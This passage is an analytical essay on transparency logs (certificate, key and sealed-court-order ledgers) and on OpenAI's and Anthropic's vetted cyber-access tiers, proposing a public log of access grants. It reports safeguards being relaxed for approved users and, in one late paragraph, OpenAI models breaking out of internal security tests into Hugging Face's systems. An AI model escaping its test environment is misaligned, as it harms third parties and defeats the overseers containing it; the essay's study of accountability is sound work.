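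An alert service finds false certificates by counting. If the owner has ordered 40 certificates and the logs contain 41 hidden entries, one is either false or forgotten. The owner can open the 40 with its own salts and ask the CA about the remaining one. The CA should be able to revoke it by its serial number without knowing the name, which partly answers the objection on Mozilla's list. But if the CA insisted that the owner had ordered the certificate, the owner would have little evidence to disprove it.

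Outsiders could no longer notice errors in the hidden part. For example, the scheme could have concealed some of Fina's names that contained spaces, and then only the owner could have found the error.

### Reporting a missing certificate without identifying it

Eskandarian and colleagues also addressed a privacy problem: a browser that reports a certificate missing from a log reveals which site somebody visited. They proposed using a zero-knowledge proof instead, which convinces the recipient that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

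The proof requires a log to keep its entries in strict order of time. Suppose entry 500 is dated 12:00:01, entry 501 is dated 12:00:05, and the browser has an SCT from the same log dated 12:00:03. The certificate should be between them, but no entry can come between 500 and 501, so the log has left it out. The browser commits to the two positions and the three times, then proves that the log signed all of them, that the positions are consecutive, and that the SCT's time is between the other two. The times must also stay hidden, because otherwise Google could visit a suspected site and check whether its SCT fitted the gap.

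On a laptop, the proof took about five seconds to create and under three to check, and it was 333 kilobytes. That would be slow for ordinary browsing but acceptable for a rare accusation. Google would have to trust monitors to check that the log keeps its entries in order, and users would have to trust Google to act on the report.

The method works best for sites that outsiders can't reach. If a log had dropped a single certificate from a public website, Google could find it by testing every public certificate. The proof by itself doesn't identify the certificate, so Google wouldn't know which one to block. A variant reveals the certificate's hash so that other browsers can refuse the certificate.

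### Key transparency

Encrypted messaging apps face the same problem as browsers. A provider keeps a directory that links each user's name to a public key, and a dishonest provider could substitute its own key and read the messages. Publishing the directory would expose the substitution, but it would also reveal who uses the app.

Hicks describes CONIKS, a system that makes the directory checkable without making it readable. It uses a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The holder can prove to others that a given result is correct. A simplified directory with eight positions, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, works like this:

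1. The provider applies the function to "alice" and gets position 101.
2. It puts Alice's key at that position in a Merkle tree.
3. At intervals it signs the tree's root together with a hash of the previous signed root.
4. Alice's app asks for "alice". The provider returns the position, the proof that 101 is correct, the key, and three hashes leading to the root.
5. The app checks that the key is Alice's own, recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one.

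If no "alice" has registered, the provider shows that position 101 is empty. A real directory has so many positions that two names practically never share one.

An outsider with a copy of the tree can't work out Alice's position in it, as they could if it were a plain hash of her name. To find out whether she is listed, they have to ask the provider, which can refuse or limit requests. CONIKS answers requests for other people's names because anyone who wants to write to Alice must be able to ask for her key. A stricter directory could show each person only their own entry, but it would need a reliable way to identify the person asking. Hicks notes that impostors have used the European right of access to personal data to obtain other people's data.

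Only Alice can tell whether the key in her entry is false. The provider still knows every name and can see who looks up whom. Users also depend on one another's apps to compare signed roots, since the provider could show different users different data.

Sorting entries by position makes one person's entry quick to find, but proving that nothing has disappeared between two versions takes much more data than in a certificate log. Later designs therefore record every signed root of the directory in a second tree ordered by time. Users then have to work together to check that the two trees agree.

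### Sealed court orders

The methods so far protect a name that its owner already knows. Court-ordered surveillance is harder because the person under surveillance must not find out, and so can't check anything. American police who want somebody's email apply to a judge, who may order a company such as Google to hand it over. Judges often seal the order and forbid the company to tell the user. In 2016 American agencies sent Google 27,850 requests covering 57,392 accounts, figures known only because Google published them.

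Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, started from complaints by a federal judge, Stephen Smith. Courts forget sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent, and hardly anyone is in a position to appeal. Smith wanted every order to have a public cover sheet with basic facts such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues designed a public, append-only ledger that could reveal less than the cover sheet and prove more:

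1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal ends.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment, then hands over the data. It posts its own commitment and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
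4. When the seal ends, anyone can ask the court to open the commitment and can check the order against it.

In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, a forger could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment. The company receiving the order would still have had to check the ledger before complying.

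The ledger could reveal an investigation. In a quiet district, a single new commitment from the local judge might alert a criminal gang. A judge could therefore sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts. The agency could prove that its request matches one of the last thousand orders without revealing which. These proofs were 287 bytes long and took up to a couple of minutes to create, and checking one against a thousand orders took about a third of a second.

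The courts could also publish totals without any judge disclosing their own figures. Suppose one judge issued seven orders and another issued five. Each splits the number into random pieces that add up to it and sends one piece to each of three higher courts:

| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 40 | −52 | 19 | 7 |
| Second judge | −13 | 30 | −12 | 5 |
| Published by each court | 27 | −22 | 7 | 12 |

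The three published numbers add up to 12, the correct total, and no court can work out either judge's figure from its own pieces. The real design uses the twelve regional courts of appeals, and the figures stay secret as long as at least one court's server is secure. In tests with random data, adding figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges exceeded some threshold took tens of minutes for large groups.

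The public could verify how many orders the courts had recorded, that the recorded requests matched those orders, and that courts opened orders on time. It would have to trust judges to post every order, and trust whoever set up the proof system, because anyone who kept the random numbers from the setup could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest sharing the setup among several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and other branches of government, so that one honest participant would be enough to prevent this.

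An agency and a company could collude to avoid the system by posting nothing. Frankle and colleagues admit that cryptography can't prevent this and rely instead on the trial judge to check that the ledger contains the right entries before accepting the data as evidence. They also propose the design for the secret court that oversees national-security surveillance, which would be a harder case because much of the data from that surveillance may never be used in a trial.

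## How AI companies grant cyber access and what outsiders can see

An AI company can choose whether to leave a public trace when it grants cyber access, whereas the ledger that Frankle and colleagues designed would require a judge to leave one when approving secret surveillance.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both block ordinary users from some kinds of hacking work and lift some of those blocks for people they have vetted. They don't want to remove the ability altogether, because defenders need it too. A model that can find a flaw in a power company's software and write an exploit, a working attack on that flaw, is as useful to the company's security team as to an intruder. Both companies therefore consider who is asking, and during 2026 they introduced application procedures, tiers and conditions for access.

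### OpenAI: from an identity check to Daybreak Red

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). On 14 April, the company set out to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the highest tiers would also get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work.

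An example in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what approval changes. A user asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For an approved user, it writes the exploit. The user then asks for a test on a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even for an approved user, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack tool and tries it on a local test copy. The request includes only the site's address and no evidence that the user is allowed to attack it, so the decision to help has to rely on OpenAI's earlier approval of the user.

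OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. In August it introduced two tiers, Blue for common defensive work and Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. In November, as OpenAI describes on its help pages, an individual got Blue access as follows:

1. The applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak.
2. They switch on a stricter sign-in setting and register a physical security key, a small device whose secret nobody can copy.
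3. They verify their identity.
4. OpenAI reviews the application.
5. After approval, the user turns Daybreak on, because it is off by default.

When OpenAI reviews applicants, it considers identity and trust checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Existing individual users had until 1 October to register a security key, which prevents someone from taking over a grantee's account with only a stolen password.

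Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company's security skills and planned work. After OpenAI approves the company, the administrator chooses which employees or projects get access. In May, OpenAI let organisations simply attest that their sign-in systems resisted phishing, whereas individuals had to use OpenAI's own security setting for its most permissive models.

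Only businesses can apply for Red, though a few individuals have it as exceptions. OpenAI does not explain on its help pages how they got it. The newest cyber model, announced on 5 November in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires an additional approval that covers only that model. OpenAI also checks the customer's security setup, and programs that use the model must connect from network addresses on an approved list.

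Grantees may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They must also accept a policy against cyber abuse, which covers exceeding that permission. They may not resell the access or build it into products for their own customers. OpenAI said in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission.

Approval does not include zero data retention, under which the AI company keeps no copy of a customer's requests or the model's answers. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the use of its permissive models with zero data retention, especially on other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using the models and why. Customers who want zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber must first set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

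An individual loses access by switching off the stricter sign-in setting, having no qualifying key or moving to a plan that doesn't qualify. OpenAI also mentions other "eligibility or policy" decisions, and users affected by those have to follow the instructions in their notice. Someone who fixes a sign-in problem has to verify their identity again and pass another review. The help pages cover security keys in detail but don't explain which kinds of misuse end a grant, or how quickly.

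### Partners who serve their own customers

The ban on serving customers has an exception for OpenAI's partners. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was starting a partner programme in which security vendors could use its models in what they sell. OpenAI expanded the programme in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026), and by September partners were announcing more than 35 products and services.

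A partner applies, discusses its plans with OpenAI, builds the product with help from OpenAI's engineers and launches it. OpenAI distinguishes products that give customers "curated outputs" from services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives only the result. Both should limit customers' direct access to the model.

One approval can now affect hundreds of organisations that OpenAI may never have vetted. Symantec had similar trouble accounting for what partners such as CrossCert had approved. OpenAI's partners have a narrower role, since they don't grant access to the model itself. But a count of approved organisations doesn't show how many customers the partners serve.

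### Anthropic: from fifty partners to three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking for general release, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it invited about 150 more, in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose partners because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

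On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had relaxed safeguards on its less capable models for vetted security teams. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems or a client's. Its review can take weeks, but eligible applicants get Defense Access in the meantime. Specialized Access is for the few organisations allowed to test systems such as power grids and aircraft controls.

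Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* lists Anthropic's requirements for access. The Defense tier requires identity verification and a subscription. The Red Team tier requires business verification, phishing-resistant sign-in and controlled credentials. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

| Tier | Who can get it | Main work allowed |
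|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses, plus a few individuals by exception | Advanced security tests, controlled research into flaws |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | The same, with the strongest cyber model |
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, software maintainers, researchers with a record | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws |
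| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A small group vetted with the US government | Also tests of high-risk systems |

Anthropic requires grantees to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. It plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, organisations already approved to use its two strongest models without data retention may also do so in this programme. Even for grantees with Red Team Access, Anthropic blocks some actions as they happen, such as deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them.

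Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a new review for the models they already used. This spares reliable partners some paperwork, but it also carries their original approvals over into the new rules. If Anthropic wrongly approved one of the first 200 organisations, the change of programme did not include a review that might have caught the mistake.

The US government can also cut off access that Anthropic has granted. In 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, another of its top models. The interruption did not end the programmes, and by October Anthropic was offering the models' successors, but a grantee can evidently lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

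### How much one approval unlocks

OpenAI measured the effect of its tiers on an internal set of advanced requests, such as ones to chain several exploits together or get around a login. The results are in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
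| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue approval makes little difference for this kind of work, though it does help with more ordinary defensive tasks. With Red approval, the model goes from completing almost none of these requests to completing 19 of every 20. OpenAI would therefore give an impostor fairly little by approving them for Blue, but much more by approving them for Red.

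Anthropic ran a similar test with Claude Opus 5.5, a generally available model, on ten multi-stage attack exercises with five attempts at each. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and the safeguards blocked the other 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked nothing, 34 attempts succeeded, and the other 16 failed only because of the limits of the model's skill.

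Both tests come from the companies that designed the tiers, and an outsider could repeat only the part that concerns ordinary users. They also measure how much the models help, not how well the companies choose who gets access. But the results suggest that a check on access grants would be most useful for Red and Anthropic's upper tiers, where a small number of mistakes is probably more dangerous than a few thousand Blue accounts.

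### Who should decide

In April OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria and automated identity checks to replace decisions by its staff. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Later that month, OpenAI's action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* made "democratizing" cyber defence its first aim, with stronger vetting for stronger capabilities. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* lists what OpenAI expects of the most trusted users under the plan, including legal attestations, reports of abuse and acceptance of monitoring.

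Anthropic's first concern was the danger of releasing Mythos too early. In June it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed the safeguards needed for general release. Cyber skills are useful for both attack and defence, so safeguards have to prevent misuse without blocking defenders. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without protections against misuse. In the meantime, a small group of organisations whose software matters to millions of people could fix as many flaws as possible.

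The obvious weakness of Anthropic's approach is its small scale. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, but it had only about 200 partners, at most about 0.1 per cent of that number. A small hospital's software supplier might have as much to fear from an attack as a large bank but would not have been among the partners.

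OpenAI's approach has a different problem. A certificate authority checks whether an applicant controls a domain, which has a definite answer. An identity check can similarly confirm who an applicant is, but it can't establish that they will attack only their own systems. Whether they have the "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" is a matter of judgement, however objective the rest of the process is. In practice, OpenAI is the sole judge of that, at least for its own models, and its support staff can neither override a failed verification nor explain the checks behind it.

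By late 2026 the two companies' access policies had become more similar. Anthropic had opened a tier to individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. OpenAI was withholding its strongest capabilities from Blue users, and GPT-6.2 Astra relaxed its refusals only for organisations with Red approval. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* repeats a complaint by security researchers, first reported by TechCrunch, that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage to attackers, who can download freely available models and strip out the safeguards. OpenAI's own figure of 2.0% supports the researchers on advanced work.

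The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos, critics made the related argument that open models could already do similar things, which would make the restrictions look like marketing. That seems too dismissive now. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and more than 9,300 fixes have followed. It is harder to judge how much better Mythos was than the alternatives, since nobody gave the same partners an open model and counted the flaws they found with it.

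The remaining disagreement is mainly about the government's role. Anthropic involves the US government in each decision about its top tier. OpenAI's April plan calls for coordination with government in general terms, and on its help pages OpenAI describes approval as its own decision. A government may have information that a company lacks, such as whether an applicant is under investigation. But governments also use these models, and a foreign power company may not want Washington to review its application. For those applicants, joint vetting means that two organizations decide in private instead of one.

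### Which grantees have names

Most of what the public knows about grantees comes from announcements that suit both the company and the grantee. OpenAI named its first participants on 16 April in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). It has since published endorsements from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk, and agreed to give Microsoft access to its most capable models in return for help protecting OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also names public bodies: NATO's communications agency, Ukraine's digital ministry and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. ENISA, which wrote the analysis of DigiNotar's collapse, is also a grantee.

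Anthropic named launch partners including Apple, Amazon, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Its June announcement described the next 150 by industry without naming any. Some partners disclosed their own access. Hale (2026), in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, called BT the first British company to join publicly, so others may already have joined without announcing it. A small number of Indian organisations also got access, but nobody disclosed which ones, as Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported the same month.

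Some of this silence is reasonable. A water utility that announces its access reveals that it is looking for flaws it may not have fixed yet, and an individual researcher may not want to become a target for thieves. But these reasons don't apply equally to every grantee, and companies that stand to gain from the publicity have been willing to announce their access. The named organisations are probably a poor sample of all grantees, because they are the ones people would expect to have access.

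OpenAI's totals are hard to compare. Its April target was thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In September, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence and law enforcement organisations. A workspace is an account that a group shares, so one company could have several. The April figures may not include the same kinds of user. In November the figure was still "thousands". Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these figures how fast the programme grew or how many people have Red access.

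In these announcements, the companies don't report how many applicants they turned down, or how many grantees later lost access and why. OpenAI's review would look much more selective if it had approved 2,000 organisations out of 20,000 than if it had approved 2,000 out of 2,100. Data on withdrawals would show whether the companies ever find their own mistakes, a question outsiders were also left with after the Symantec case.

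### What an outsider can check

Anyone can look up outside evidence for some claims about these programmes. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and Google published an identifier for one of them and fixed it. Poland's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik network equipment, and MikroTik released fixes.

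Larger totals require more trust. Anthropic's count of 129,000 flaws came from a survey of partners, which Punto Informatico puts at 33 organisations. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher. If there were about 200 partners, the full group was about six times as large as the 33, so the estimate is right only if the others found nearly as much on average. The partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer. Outsiders can check some of the published fixes but not the rest of the survey.

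| Claim | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| A named organisation has access | Ask that organisation |
| About 2,000 organisations and workspaces use Daybreak | Nothing without a list |
| Every grantee met the criteria | Nothing, because the reviews are private |
| Ordinary users meet refusals | Try the public models |
| Approved users get more help | Nothing without approval |
| Grantees found serious flaws | Look up the published fixes |

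Outsiders can check some claims, mostly about the models' successes, but they have to take the vetting almost entirely on trust. Suppose somebody applied for Daybreak Red in the name of a real water utility, with a convincing website and a forged letter. The utility would know at once that the application was false if it saw it. OpenAI offers applicants a page for checking their own eligibility, but its help pages describe no way for the utility to find out that someone else had obtained access in its name.

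### A fault in OpenAI's own checks

OpenAI's verification has failed at least once. By mid-November, OpenAI had posted a short apology on its help page for users with access problems. It had corrected a "technical issue" in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. OpenAI called this its own error and told those users to apply again under the current rules, but did not promise to restore their access.

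OpenAI did not explain there what the fault was, how many accounts it affected or how long it lasted. The fault may have let through people who had not properly proved their identity, or it may have damaged the records of people who had, so that OpenAI could no longer tell the two groups apart. The demand for new verification is consistent with both. Either way, OpenAI had active grants that it could not confirm were valid, and some could have been wrongful. The fault concerned the Blue tier, where OpenAI's own test suggests that an impostor would have gained little help with advanced attacks.

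The public learned of OpenAI's lapse only because legitimate users would otherwise have wondered why their access had disappeared. The notice is written as customer support, with instructions for people who can't restart their verification. After a comparable lapse at a certificate authority (CA), anyone could ask on Mozilla's public tracker how many certificates were affected and check the answer against the Certificate Transparency logs. Outsiders could ask OpenAI the same question about its Blue accounts, but they would have no log entries to check the answer against.

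## What a log of AI access grants would contain, and who could require it

A public log of access grants would have let outsiders check OpenAI's account of its mistake. But CAs logged all their certificates only after Chrome began to reject unlogged ones, so a log of grants would need someone with similar power to enforce logging. Whether anyone has that power depends on which part of the certificate system an AI company corresponds to.

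### Is the AI company the authority or the browser?

An AI company that grants access is more naturally compared to a CA, with the access grant in place of the certificate and a wrongful grant in place of a mis-issued one. But a certificate is useful only if someone else's software accepts it, which is why Chrome could set conditions for CAs. OpenAI both issues its grants and honours them on its own service, so no other company has to accept them. Google also owns both a CA and a browser, but Apple and Mozilla check Google's certificates too. Nobody does the same for grants from OpenAI or Anthropic.

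The headline of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) is fair. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic decides who gets access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. OpenAI is less comfortable with that role, at least in public. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, that the company should not be "the sole determinants" of who gets its tools.

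An outside gatekeeper appeared in June 2026. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and did not name them. OpenAI objected to the process becoming the "long-term default". Unlike Chrome, which requires certificates to be publicly logged, the government did not require the access grants to be published.

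An AI company can also be compared to Chrome, and its grantees to the CAs. OpenAI and Anthropic already set conditions for grantees and can cut off anyone who breaks them, so they could also require disclosure. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a non-profit that studies automated decisions, similarly wanted the EU's AI Act to make users of high-risk systems register every use before it began. The draft required suppliers to register the systems, which would not have shown the public who used them, where or for what.

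This comparison offers a working gatekeeper, but it would put the duty to disclose on the wrong party, the applicant. When OpenAI approves an impostor, the mistake is OpenAI's, and the impostor would presumably lie on a disclosure form just as they did on the application.

A logging requirement for grantees suits partners that serve their own customers. In its April action plan, OpenAI said it would reach smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries, because many of these organizations can't run the models themselves. OpenAI could require each intermediary to log the customers it serves. Somebody else has to require OpenAI to log the grants it makes itself.

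### The nearest published proposals

Nobody appears to have published a plan for a public log of access grants. The closest proposal concerns the US government's role in access. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. By August about 100 organisations had access to models through this process, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy called for published criteria, yearly statistics on the reviews, and prompt public notice whenever a review ends in a restriction. She also proposed a public log of any waivers that excuse officials from reporting. That log would not list the organisations with access, but published criteria would help people judge a grant.

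Older proposals dealt mostly with the models. Carnegie Endowment (2023) proposed registering large generative models, but without the public database in the EU's draft law. It expected most of those who complied to be harmless, so anyone who avoided registering would stand out and deserve a closer look. The EU went ahead with its database. Under *Recital 131* of the EU AI Act, companies register high-risk systems there, and public authorities must also register before using one. The Act keeps entries about policing and border control in a section closed to the public.

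Neither OpenAI's April plan nor its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, includes a public register. The letter, which lists supporting organisations, calls for governments to expand trusted access faster. It also calls for AI companies to make the identities of AI agents traceable, but not the identities of organisations that receive restricted models.

The entry and the log below are therefore an illustration and not anybody's plan.

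### One entry

Suppose Northwater, an invented water utility, gets access to an AI company's most permissive cyber model. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Northwater's entry |
|---|---|
| Company and tier | Company A, advanced testing tier |
| Kind of grantee | Organisation, water supply, Ireland |
| Basis of vetting | Company register, call to the listed number, security review, approval by two reviewers |
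| Start and end | 3 March to 1 June 2027 |
| Conditions | Own systems only, data kept for misuse checks, fixed network addresses |
| Grantee | "Northwater Ltd", or a commitment to that name |
| Earlier entry | The grant that this one renews |

The basis of vetting needs the most care, because readers would learn nothing from "verified" alone. OpenAI has said that access should depend on identity, use case, security posture and defensive impact, so it could state how it checked each one. The entry should also show what kind of staff approved the grant. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026), an enterprise asked for access through an OpenAI representative in April 2026. Outsiders would want to know if that representative also had sales targets.

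The end date limits the damage from a mistake, as it does with certificates. If a grant lasts 90 days, the company has to review Northwater four times a year. This is inconvenient for everyone, so a company might reasonably choose one-year grants for its less powerful tiers.

Entries in an append-only log can't be deleted, so withdrawing Northwater's grant would mean adding an entry that refers to the original and gives a date and a reason. OpenAI's plan lists several steps short of removal, such as stricter blocking, lower quotas and requiring the user to sign in again. Publishing those steps could warn a suspect during an investigation. The log needs new entries only for removals and changes of tier, because the lesser steps don't change the publicly recorded terms of the grant.

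Reasons for withdrawing access would have to come from a short fixed list, perhaps "expired", "grantee's request", "condition not met", "misuse" and "company's error". "Misuse" is a serious accusation to put in a permanent record, and a company that fears a lawsuit would probably choose "condition not met" whenever it could. Even so, a count of withdrawals under "company's error" would have been useful in November, when OpenAI removed its affected Blue accounts.

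### A log of 4,096 grants

OpenAI's April target was thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, so a log of 4,096 grants is about the right size. The number is also convenient because it equals 2^12.

If a log has 4,096 entries, numbered from 0 to 4,095, and Northwater's is number 2,741, the operator can prove that it is in the log by supplying 12 hashes. The first covers the neighbouring entry, the second covers the neighbouring pair, the third covers a group of four, and so on up to a group of 2,048. Together they cover the other 4,095 entries. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 384 bytes.

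The entry's number determines the order in which to combine them. In binary, 2,741 is 101010110101. Reading from the right, a 1 means that the supplied hash goes on the left, and a 0 means that it goes on the right:

1. Hash Northwater's entry.
2. The last digit is 1, so put the hash of entry 2,740 on the left and hash the pair.
3. The next digit is 0, so put the hash that covers entries 2,742 and 2,743 on the right.
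4. The next digit is 1, so put the hash that covers entries 2,736 to 2,739 on the left.
5. Do the same for the remaining nine digits and compare the result with the signed root.

If the company makes one more grant, the tree gains a level. Northwater's proof grows to 13 hashes, or 416 bytes, while the newest entry's proof is only one hash. It also takes one hash to show that the log of 4,097 entries still contains all of the old log.

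These savings matter much less here than for certificates. At a kilobyte per entry, the log is about 4 megabytes, and renewing each grant every 90 days would add about 17 megabytes a year. A journalist could keep a complete copy on a phone and recompute the root in seconds. Journalists could also compare their 32-byte roots by text message, which would detect split views more simply than any method browsers have used.

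If Northwater attacked a hospital and the company tried to hide the grant by deleting it from the log, checking the log against an old signed root of the Merkle tree would expose the deletion. A computer can also check Northwater's proof that its grant was logged without downloading everyone else's entries. The Merkle tree can't reveal a grant that the company never logged.

### Four wrongful grants

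A log is only useful if somebody can recognise a bad entry, and the answer differs a good deal between kinds of mistake.

| Wrongful grant | Who could notice, with an open name | Who could notice, with a hidden name |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor using Northwater's name | Northwater | Northwater, through a lookup service |
| Grant outside the criteria | Rivals, refused applicants, journalists | Anyone, but only from the other fields |
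| Lapsed grant still in force | The grantee, the company, an auditor | The same |
| Genuine firm with bad intentions | People who know the firm's past | Nobody |

An impostor might use a forged letter to obtain a grant in Northwater's name. If the log makes the name public, Northwater could find an entry it can't account for, as Google did in 2015. Northwater would have very few entries, so it wouldn't have Cloudflare's trouble with noisy alerts. But a utility that has never dealt with an AI company has little reason to check the log, so someone would have to run a service that emails every firm named in a new entry.

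A cheaper defence would be for the AI company to write to the address in the official company register before approving anyone. Northwater would then learn of the fraud without any log. The log gives Northwater another chance to discover the fraud if the AI company skips that step or an employee is involved.

If the entry holds only a commitment, Northwater can't recognise it. The AI company could therefore run a lookup service modelled on the key directories in messaging apps. Anyone who proved they represented Northwater could ask what was filed under its registration number and verify the answer. For proof, the AI company could have them place a code on Northwater's website, much as CAs do. An impostor could still register a separate firm called Northwater Services. Northwater's staff might spot that name on an open list, but a lookup under their own number wouldn't show it.

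Readers of the log could spot a grant outside the criteria only if the criteria were published. Some of OpenAI's rules are public and simple enough for a program to check. For example, only businesses can apply for Red, so a program would flag each exception made for an individual. It could also flag an entry with no end date or no security review. The vaguer criteria leave room for argument, and rivals and refused applicants would be the most willing to argue. A small security firm that OpenAI had turned down, for example, would read its larger competitors' entries closely.

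Hiding the names would prevent most of that, but the remaining fields could still reveal favouritism. De Mooy calls the government's list an industrial policy without accountability, and worries that smaller firms and researchers will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it. If 3,900 of the 4,096 entries belonged to large American companies, anyone could count them without learning their names.

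Northwater's grant ends on 1 June and nobody renews it, but a fault leaves the access working. The log shows an expired grant, so nothing looks wrong. Only Northwater, the AI company or an auditor who can see the accounts could discover the fault, and Northwater may be happy to keep the access. The log helps here only if a computer checks it before every use.

A log entry for a genuine firm with bad intentions would be true in every field. Certificate logs have the same limit, since the site that imitated PayPal had a certificate for a domain its owner really controlled. Publishing the firm's name might help if it has a history of misconduct, because researchers who track spyware vendors, for example, might recognise it, but a firm with a clean record would pass. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits even approved users from stealing data, creating malware and testing without authorisation.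 Those offences happen after the grant, so evidence of them would be in the use records. The log could later help an investigator who suspects that an attacker used a restricted model and wants to know who had access to it that week.

Some dangerous uses involve no grantee. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken out of internal security tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure the full risk. A log of grants to customers would not have recorded this. To cover it, OpenAI would have to log its internal exemptions from safeguards as if they were grants to itself.

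### Would a public list help attackers?

An attacker who can't pass the vetting for a permissive model can try to steal a grantee's account, and a public list of grantees would show which accounts to target. Strangers already search certificate logs for new domain names, so they would probably read a list of grantees too.

How much the list would add to the risk of stolen accounts depends on how high that risk already is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 organisations have the most permissive tier and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If publication raised each organisation's chance to 1.5%, that figure would rise to about 78%. With this many grantees, the companies would need good protection against stolen accounts whether or not a list existed, so OpenAI's requirement that individuals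 use physical security keys seems more important than keeping the list secret.

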